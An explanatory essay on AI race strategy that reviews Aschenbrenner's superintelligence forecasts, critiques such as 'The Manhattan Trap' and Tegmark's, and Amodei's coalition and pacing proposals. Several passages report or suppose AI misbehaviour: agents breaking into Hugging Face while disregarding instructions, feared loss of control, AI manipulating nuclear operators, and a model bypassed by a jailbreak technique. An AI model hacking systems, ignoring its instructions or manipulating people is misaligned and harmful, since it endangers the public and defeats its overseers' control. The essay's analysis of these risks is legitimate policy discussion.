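In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he means by AGI. He gets the date by extending trends. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about threefold a year, and better algorithms had multiplied its effect by about the same factor, for a roughly tenfold yearly rise in what he calls effective compute. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", which means helping a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or time to reason.

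He compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student, though he admits the comparison is highly imperfect. Between the two models, raw training compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, and better algorithms contributed another 10 to 100 times. He expected effective compute, which combines the two, to grow about 100,000 times in the four years after GPT-4, enough for another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At the steady trend it would grow only 10,000 times in four years, so his figure requires spending on compute to grow faster.

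*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* describes using AGI to do AI research. It estimates that the computers of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at many times human speed. (Chan and colleagues later estimated 20 million, with a margin of error wide enough to include 100 million.) These automated researchers might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year.

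Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of compute for experiments the most serious obstacle. He accepts that a million times more research effort won't bring a million times more progress, but he finds it hard to believe that automated researchers couldn't use the same compute ten times as well, by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments. He also reports an objection from James Bradbury, who points out that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which suggests that extra researchers may not speed things up much. Aschenbrenner allows that the last parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, and expects superintelligence at the end of the decade.

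In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to estimate the military value of a lead in superintelligence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary development, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

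By the same arithmetic, a three-month lead equals about two and a half years of ordinary development, which would not be enough to overwhelm a rival. Aschenbrenner still thinks it plausible that a few months could decide the outcome, but that claim depends on a different argument. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it, and the first superintelligent systems might disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. Nobody has evidence that such an attack would work against a major military power.

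Unlike Iraq, China also has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He mentions Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. This is weaker support than he suggests, because the same interception rate against 300 nuclear missiles would still let three through.

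He does not expect the United States to keep its lead without effort. China can make older-generation chips that he considers good enough, and in the previous decade it built about as much new generating capacity as the whole United States has. It could also steal the algorithms or a finished model and then start its own intelligence explosion.

The lead matters for safety as well as for war. American developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that they could control their systems, or move much of their compute to alignment research (work on making AI reliably do what its developers intend). A two-year lead would give them time for this, but with a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner writes, they would almost certainly race on. He calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful", because any government that understood the danger would also understand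 how much it could gain by cheating.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. This is mainly a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane option. The government would not have to nationalise the laboratories. It could form a joint venture with them and the cloud companies, and the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could keep out Chinese intelligence on its own, and he does not want a chief executive to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. It is disputed whether merging the companies would make anyone safer.

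Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, and ask in return for safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. His models are the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Under the Baruch plan, by contrast, the United States made its offer while the Soviet Union was still free to build its own bomb, which it did. Aschenbrenner would wait until China could no longer win, which makes a refusal less likely but also leaves China no means of enforcing America's promises.

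### How the forecasts have fared

| Forecast of June 2024 | His date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches PhD-level experts on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions | One or two generations of models | Met: OpenAI reported this of o1 in September 2024 |
| Chinese state obtains key AGI breakthroughs from American companies | Mid-2026 | No public proof |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Missed |
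| AI can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | Open, with partial progress |
| American government AGI project | Late 2026 to 2028 | Open: the leading laboratories still compete as separate companies |
| Superintelligence | 2030 | Open |

A writer on the EA Forum had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, grade the essay against evidence from March 2026. The resulting post, *How did Leopold do* (2026), identifies revenue as the clearest miss, since the best figure at the time was $60 billion. A reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't so bad with months still to go. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, so revenue was rising as the essay forecast, but more slowly.

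The forecast about leaks is harder to judge. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted Aschenbrenner's warning that America would "leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a government programme, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders cannot check this. Chinese models have stayed about six or seven months behind, which suggests that China has not stolen everything it needed, although a shortage of chips could also explain the gap.

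Anthropic reports that 26 per cent of research and development is done with only high-level supervision, which is much of the way to his 2027 forecast for automated research. But the figure is the company's own, and the models METR tested made only small contributions.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far done worse than his technical ones. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* agrees, pointing to commercial deals and looser export controls where he had expected tighter security. He thought a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking by itself, would help push Washington into a government project. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but by October there was still no merged project.

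### What Washington means by winning

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top annual recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would receive the money through long-term contracts, and the Pentagon would give their orders its highest priority rating. The recommendation adopted Aschenbrenner's call for a race but omitted the parts meant to make it safe, with no provision for slowing down and no offer to rivals.

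According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials in the Biden administration had already accepted the idea that whoever reached AGI first would stay dominant for good. That idea helped justify their restrictions on chip sales to China. Trump's officials kept the language of a race but mostly dropped AGI from it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, winning meant that the world would run on American technology, not China's.

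The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Most of its measures promote building and selling AI, including fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American chips, models and software to allied countries. The plan keeps export controls on adversaries, but it also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone could download, including the Chinese army.

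Commercial dominance means having a large share of the world's customers and a strong influence over technical standards, while a decisive advantage means that a rival's armed forces can no longer resist. America has long had commercial dominance in computer operating systems, but this has not given it decisive military power over China. The two aims also call for opposite policies on chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. But if a few months' lead could decide a war, as Aschenbrenner believes, selling China those chips would be close to arming the enemy.

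Trump's words fit either aim. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) relays a September 2026 Reuters report that Trump rejected calls to slow development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". He didn't explain what the winner gets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a little clearer in a post earlier that year, quoted by Transformer, which said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". Setting a standard is a form of hegemony that doesn't require defeating China's army. Neither statement shows that the government has adopted Aschenbrenner's plan.

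### The Manhattan Trap

Soon after the Commission's report, the AI policy researchers Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied with the paper "The Manhattan Trap". They argue in six steps that the beliefs that would justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is too dangerous.

1. Superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it.
2. Rival governments understand this and act on it rationally.
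3. A government that expects to lose therefore has a strong reason to stop the leader, by sabotage or by force, so a race makes war between great powers more likely.
4. A race leaves less time to make sure that people can control the AI, so they are more likely to lose control of it.
5. If the winner does keep control, the people who direct the AI gain so much power that liberal democracy at home is in danger.
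6. Both sides would therefore do better to hold back together, and each should do so if it can trust the other.

Someone who wants a race could avoid the trap by denying that AI gives a decisive advantage. AI might only make a country richer and its army somewhat better, as earlier technologies have done, and rivals would then have little reason to risk a war over it. This position is consistent and close to what Sacks believes, but it doesn't support a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because falling a few months behind would matter little. Aschenbrenner can't use this reply, since he accepts the strongest form of the claim that the advantage is decisive.

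Rivals might also fail to see what is at stake. Transformer presents evidence that the Chinese government treats AI more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon. Its main national plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, though the five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI. Officials have also made no concerted move to centralise computing power. So the United States might build up a lead before China reacts. But naming a programme after the Manhattan Project makes it harder to do this quietly. When the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

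The third step, that a losing government would attack, is open to a serious objection. Attacking a nuclear power is extremely dangerous, and a government may not know how close its rival is until too late. The United States did not bomb the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, even when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But Katzke and Futerman's argument requires only a higher risk of war, and sabotage would be a less risky first move than bombing. Those who favour deterrence by threat of sabotage base their strategy on this. Aschenbrenner concedes most of the point in a footnote to *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he writes that there will be "a big incentive" to disable enemy clusters before their owner gains a permanent lead. His offer to China is meant partly to prevent such an attack, but it would arrive when China had most to fear, and China would have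 to trust a promise that nobody could enforce.

Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by giving time for safety work. For that to work, the lead would need to be about two years. The United States' present lead of six or seven months would barely cover the six-month delay he describes, leaving almost no time for another, and he expects the dangers to keep changing from week to week. Export controls and better security could lengthen the lead without speeding up anyone's AI development, so they fit his argument better than a crash programme does.

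The weakest part of the case is his reliance on the American constitution to answer the threat to democracy and the trust premise as a whole.

The main point of dispute is the claim that both sides would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers joint restraint to every other outcome but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a government values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If a race between both were less dangerous and worth 2, it would need to be more than two-thirds sure. If racing alone were worth 5, it should race whatever its rival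 did.

The disagreement is mainly about whether victory by one country is better than joint restraint. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would be good for nearly everyone, and that joint restraint would break down anyway. Katzke and Futerman value victory much less because they think the victor would probably face a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

The best reply to them is that a rival will race anyway. Even if both sides prefer restraint, a government that can't see into its rival's data centres may reasonably expect the rival to cheat, which makes racing the better choice. The later discussion of treaties covers whether inspectors could detect cheating. But the reply also needs evidence that the rival is racing, and so far there isn't much. In 2017, according to Transformer's account of a *New Yorker* report, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials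 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Several Chinese companies do say that they are pursuing AGI, and Beijing could change its mind quickly, so it would be as unwise to assume that China will never race as to start a race because it might.

### Technology and the outcome of wars

Other critics of AGI realism think it overrates what technology does in war. Most wars are limited, meaning that a government commits part of its strength to a particular aim and gives up when the aim no longer justifies the losses and spending. The United States spent about $2.3 trillion on its war in Afghanistan, against an enemy with hardly any modern weapons. It left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. The United States could have destroyed far more, but that wouldn't have produced the government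 it wanted.

On this view, the Gulf War is a misleading model. The coalition wanted to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait, an open desert country, and stopped once it had. When the United States set out to govern Iraq after 2003, with an even larger technological advantage, the war went on for years.

Aschenbrenner could answer that voters tire of wars because soldiers die and money runs out, and that robot armies would reduce both the deaths and the expense. That is a good answer for many limited wars. He could add that he means a different kind of war, one that disarms a nuclear rival in a single strike. But this would be total war against a country of 1.4 billion people, which the critics say a sensible government should avoid above all. If an American president would never order such an attack, the ability to carry it out would have limited value, as the American nuclear monopoly did after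 1945.

*Against Aschenbrenner* disputes his claim to be only describing the future. The post draws on Nathan Sears, who found that governments facing existential threats in the twentieth century tended to put national security ahead of the safety of humanity as a whole. Once officials treat AI as a weapon that one side must have, they favour secrecy and speed, and rivals respond in kind. Aschenbrenner's essay then helps to bring about the race it predicts. No one can measure how much influence the essay had, but the Commission's recommendation came only five months after it was published.

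### American government as the answer to the trust premise

Aschenbrenner did not write his essay as a defence of a singleton, so matching it to the older argument requires interpretation. He accepts the takeoff premise in full, and he accepts the conversion premise and extends it to nuclear powers. He acknowledges the danger of a first strike along the path and relies on a long lead to get through it.

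Aschenbrenner changes the need premise. Bostrom wanted some means of settling the few disputes that could destroy civilisation, and left open who should provide it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to provide it by enforcing a ban on the spread of superintelligence while other countries govern themselves. If America could disarm any nuclear power and stop anyone else from building superintelligence, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's test, not just a hegemon, because nothing could threaten its supremacy. Other countries would then govern themselves only under an American policy that a later president could drop.

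For the trust premise, Aschenbrenner relies on American institutions, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted a machine that would consult all of humanity. In *IV. The Project* he argues that the constitution, the courts, Congress and the habit of refusing illegal orders have long kept a powerful military in check. By contrast, OpenAI's special governance structure collapsed in its first test, the board's 2023 dispute with Altman. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leading officials, since the original Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even from the vice president. This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to a company, but it offers less to people outside the United States, who cannot vote for the president or sue in American courts. He would give allies a part in the project as a further check, but people in other countries would have to rely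 on American promises.

Aschenbrenner's argument also conflicts with his account of dictatorship. He fears a Chinese dictator with superintelligence because a robotic army and police, programmed to obey perfectly, would end the risk of coups and revolts. But the American constitution depends on officers being able to refuse a president's illegal orders, and such robots would not refuse. Any check would have to come from how engineers train the systems and from rules about who may command them. Aschenbrenner wrote that almost no one had worked on what the project's checks and balances should be.

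## A coalition of democracies with a lead in AI

Aschenbrenner would give allies a part in an American project. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, centers his plan on the coalition. He wants democracies to gain a lead in AI together, use it to defend themselves, and share the benefits with any country that accepts their terms. He has developed this plan in essays since October 2024, and Anthropic has adopted much of it as company policy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in several of the measures, because Chinese companies compete with it and, by its account, copy its models. Its arguments may still be right, but its figures need checking against other sources.

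### From the entente to a coalition open to all

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so democracies would have to work to make it do so. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot would be a share in AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition, on the model of Atoms for Peace. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated until they were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped that, at best, this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year when the Soviet Union fell and democracy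 seemed to have no rival left.

The name came from RAND. Amodei credited it in a footnote to a forthcoming RAND paper that he said laid out roughly the same strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark, who attacked the plan that same month, attributed the term to both Amodei and RAND. The later debate has been almost entirely about Amodei's version.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and many people concluded that export controls on chips had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all people to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it could not, the world would be unipolar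 for at least a while, with only the United States and its allies holding such models. Because AI can help to build better AI, they might then turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Amodei presented this takeoff premise as a possibility. He said he wanted to keep China from military dominance without denying it AI's benefits in science and medicine. The unipolar world has not arrived, since China's best models trail by only about six or seven months.

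A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described his fears at length. He writes of "powerful AI" rather than AGI, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects obedient machines to free dictators from relying on people who might refuse orders. He thinks that if one country's military controlled powerful AI and others had nothing similar, a war between them would be like one between humans and mice. He is unsure that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because AI might manipulate the people who run nuclear forces or attack the satellites that detect launches.

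Amodei concludes that only comparably powerful AI could defend against such a country. In his view, a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could defend itself, contain dictatorships and limit their abuses. He supports helping democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. He also raises, without quite endorsing it, the idea that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who reads that passage would have reason to think the coalition's aims go beyond defence.

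Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, says the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" an AI lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they act quickly. Anthropic describes four fronts of competition: how capable the models are, how well each country uses them at home, whose technology the rest of the world runs on, and which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. It ranks model capability as the most important, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

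Anthropic also rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. This fits badly with the paper's favourable scenario, in which the lead attracts partners, the partners strengthen the lead, and the lead keeps growing. If nothing interrupted this cycle, it would have much the same result as a finish line.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed terms of membership for the coalition. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, spread its economic benefits (for example by approving new drugs together), and help one another through employment crises. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded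 democracies, then admit less similar countries willing to meet its standards, and ideally grow to include the whole world. In 2024 outsiders were to support a strategy of promoting democracy, but the newer terms might allow a government that is not fully democratic to join if it followed the rules on repression.

### How chips are supposed to lead to membership

The strategy starts with chips. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate from another study that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI companies. Anthropic expects this advantage to lead to better AI, because more computing power also speeds up the search for better algorithms.

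Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting chips abroad and distilling American models. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. ChinaTalk's estimate of how far China would trail without American help falls near the bottom of Anthropic's range, so a lead of 24 months would require something more, such as AI that speeds up AI research.

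The coalition would then use its lead for defence and as bargaining power. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War, but he gives no calculation. By Aschenbrenner's conversion of AI leads into years of military progress, a three-year lead would match the military gap in the Gulf War, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would equal only ten to twenty years of ordinary progress. That would be a strong but not overwhelming advantage against a nuclear power.

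Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic wants a long lead for the sake of safety, and it adds that governments hesitate to regulate when a rival is right behind. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures show weaker safeguards against misuse, but they do not show that American companies would use a longer lead to be careful. American companies also race one another, and a lead over China would not change that.

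The last step is to make membership so attractive, and staying outside so disadvantageous, that countries keep joining. The coalition would have a lot to offer, and if China can make so few chips, it has few to spare for other countries. But a country can download a free Chinese model without joining anything, and a cheap model somewhat behind the frontier may be good enough for most purposes. Anthropic's unfavourable scenario describes this outcome, with Chinese data centres and second-tier models spread through poorer countries.

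The strategy also depends on the coalition's leading member, the United States, carrying it out. The Trump administration has not done so consistently, because some of Trump's advisers would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips. Amodei likens selling China these chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

### Whether the coalition would be a singleton

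Amodei doesn't call his coalition a singleton, so comparing the two is an interpretation. The coalition is not a singleton as long as large states stay outside it. China would keep its own government and nuclear weapons, and the democracies would have at most hegemony.

If every country joined, it would be less clear whether the coalition was a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Amodei promises that each nation would retain "full authority over its own affairs", but Bostrom's definition allows for independent members. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, which spreads because outsiders gain by joining, works much like Amodei's coalition. To qualify, the coalition would have to be able to put down threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. For example, if a member began to build the kind of surveillance state that the rules forbid, the others might cut off its chips.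 If that always forced the member to give in, the coalition would have final authority over AI. It would also have final authority over most other things if AI became the main source of military and economic power, as Amodei expects. If the member could leave and carry on alone, the coalition would be a very large alliance and not a singleton.

The United States would be the hardest member to discipline. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every company at the frontier is American. The allies could retaliate by withholding supplies, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes the chips themselves, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. This gives them more influence than a promise from Washington would, but it would work slowly because existing data centres would keep running. If Washington alone could overrule the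 other members, the coalition would be a singleton led by the American government, whatever the treaty said about sovereignty.

Amodei changes the need premise more than the other premises. He mainly fears permanent dictatorship, whereas Bostrom feared the devastation of civilisation. Even a stable balance between several AI powers would not satisfy him, because each could still repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. For the trust premise, he relies on elected governments under stricter laws. For the path premise, he hopes the coalition can outproduce and isolate its adversaries until they accept a bargain, but he says little about what happens if they attack first.

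### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark teaches at MIT and heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. His reply to *Machines of Loving Grace*, "The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion", appeared on the forum LessWrong in October 2024. He argues that the entente would fail to achieve its own goals, even for someone who cares only about American security.

1. AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, may be only a few years away.
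2. Since AGI could do AI research, systems far beyond human ability might follow soon afterwards.
3. Nobody knows how to control such systems, and developers are closer to building AGI than to solving that problem.
4. Whoever builds AGI first under these conditions will probably lose control of it.
5. The contest is therefore a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser, but here both sides lose as soon as either one finishes.
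6. Each government should therefore forbid its own companies to build AGI until they can show that they can control it.

Tegmark does not want to stop all AI. He thinks people could get nearly everything they hope for from AI, including medical discoveries and safer cars, with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems built for particular purposes. Countries could compete over these as they do in other industries. The United States and China would set national safety standards out of self-interest, because neither the US government nor the Communist Party wants to lose power to a machine. The two countries would then press others to do the same.

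The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Amodei disputes, though he does not claim that control is solved. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that theorists wrongly picture AI as pursuing a single goal with ruthless logic, while real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. He accepts that a dangerous model is possible, but denies that it is inevitable or even probable on theoretical grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers work. He believes AI can be built safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how the company would find out that it was wrong.

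Tegmark's conclusion can hold even if loss of control is not certain. Suppose a government thinks that living under a rival's lead would be a tenth as bad as losing control to machines. It should then prefer falling behind to any race with more than a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. But this holds only if the rival stays in control of what it builds. If the rival would run the same risk by itself, dropping out does not avoid that risk, and the more careful developer may have a reason to stay ahead. Tegmark answers that Beijing can see the danger too, but Amodei doubts that anyone could verify a Chinese promise.

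Another weakness of Tegmark's plan is that the line between tools and AGI is hard to draw. Companies now sell agents that write software for hours without supervision, and they developed these in small steps from systems that anybody would have called tools. A law would need a threshold that inspectors can test. Some tools might also have the effects that the entente's supporters hope for or fear from AGI. A system that only broke into computers would count as a tool, but it could still upset the military balance. So a contest over tools might be less dangerous than a race to AGI but still not safe.

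Events since 2024 have brought Amodei's position somewhat closer to Tegmark's. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm of agents that similarly disregarded its instructions could have caused catastrophic damage. He now wants to slow AI development, but not stop it.

### Who leads and who has a say

Amodei acknowledges that a democracy armed with such AI might turn it on its own citizens. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He worries that too few people would need to cooperate, since a handful of officials could run an army of drones. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, forbid the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, and give judges or a review panel the power to switch such weapons off. He suggests that the United States might even need a constitutional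 amendment.

None of these limits is law, and the United States, the coalition's strongest member, has already clashed with Amodei's company over similar ones. In March 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* mentions Anthropic's defence contract worth up to $200 million and its partnership with Palantir, a data company whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. It concludes that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy at home while Amodei tries to defend democracy against enemies abroad.

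The strategy has no procedure for what to do if the leading country stops being a reliable democracy. Amodei's terms would require every member to keep safeguards against repression, but he does not say who would judge whether the United States had kept them, or what would happen if it had not. This gap matters more as the strategy succeeds. An authoritarian turn in Washington would be a disaster mainly for Americans if several countries had comparable AI, but if only American companies had AI that capable, the other members would depend on the government they needed protection from.

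People in countries outside the coalition would have still less influence. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* describes the coalition as a model "built around a closed group of states", with universal membership as a distant hope. It argues that the rules have to cover member and non-member states because a biological weapon designed with the help of AI would kill people in both. A body that excludes much of the world will also struggle to inspect what outsiders do or to persuade them that its rules are legitimate.

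It is also unclear which countries count as democracies. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, classified 72 per cent of the world's people as living under autocracies in 2024, including those in India. A coalition that followed V-Dem's ratings would therefore represent at most 28 per cent of the world's people. One that admitted India anyway would have to explain why it made an exception for political convenience there and not elsewhere. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the public policy professional Aditya Sinha notes that every measure meant to slow China would also slow a country in third place, such as India.

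Amodei could reply that a smaller group is easier to start and that the terms would improve as more countries joined. Many international organisations began with a few members. But countries that join late usually accept rules that others wrote, and the founders would already have their lead by the time most countries were invited.

### China's response

Chinese officials have objected to closed groups for some time. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. After Amodei's September 2026 essay, the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, accused him of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to keep China out of global governance. The newsletter writer Alberto quotes this in *The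 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and also says that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The attribution to Xi is doubtful, because the phrase appears in the headline of The Decoder's article on Amodei's June essay, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The Global Times' description is hostile but close to the plan. Amodei does want to hold China back with barriers to technology, and he writes openly of a unipolar world in his 2025 essay. A Chinese government that believed him would expect a choice between submission and permanent inferiority. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and Amodei has said little in answer. Beijing might try to steal more, make its own chips faster or threaten sabotage.

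Critics also question why China is the enemy. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that the case against the Communist Party in *The Adolescence of Technology* rests largely on the Party's surveillance and repression at home. Repression at home does not show that a government would try to conquer other countries. Amodei's partial answer is that the ability to repress without human helpers would be terrible for the Chinese people even if their government left everyone else alone. That justifies refusing to sell surveillance technology, but it gives less support to seeking military predominance.

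Some writers accept the measures but object to the tone. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi agrees with Amodei about export controls but does not think "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. If each government publicly calls the other the main threat to civilisation, officials who favour talks have a harder time at home, as the Chinese safety advocates who complained about Trump's Action Plan found.

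Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts and thinks they go best when the United States has a large lead. The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports this. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb. In 1963 it agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, though it was still well behind in warheads. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A weaker power may sign a narrow agreement that benefits both sides, but it has little reason to accept limits that would make its weakness permanent.

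### A slower pace and a larger lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one behind it could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but that an extra year or two now could make a great difference.

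"Pacing", which he distinguishes from stopping, has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He proposes four levels for the agreement between governments, in increasing order of strictness: a ban on AI help with biological weapons, testing of powerful models before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause, which he considers unlikely.

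He also asks for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. This is compatible in principle with slowing down, which is safer with a long lead. The lead can even grow while the leader slows, provided the follower slows more. The difficulty is in how much each side would slow.

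In November he proposed a law barring companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop altogether, assumes for the sake of argument that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level of ability. The table shows the total delay over six generations if each wait held up the next model by its full length. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. The last column uses Amodei's figure of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

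| Wait after each new model | Greatest delay over six generations | Share of a 6 to 12 month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 12 weeks | A quarter to a half |
| 60 days | About 12 months | All of it, or twice over |
| 90 days | About 18 months | One and a half to three times |

Anthropic's own rule would provide far less time than the year or two that Amodei says he needs. The proposed law might provide that much, but the delay would use up the whole lead if China kept moving at its previous pace.

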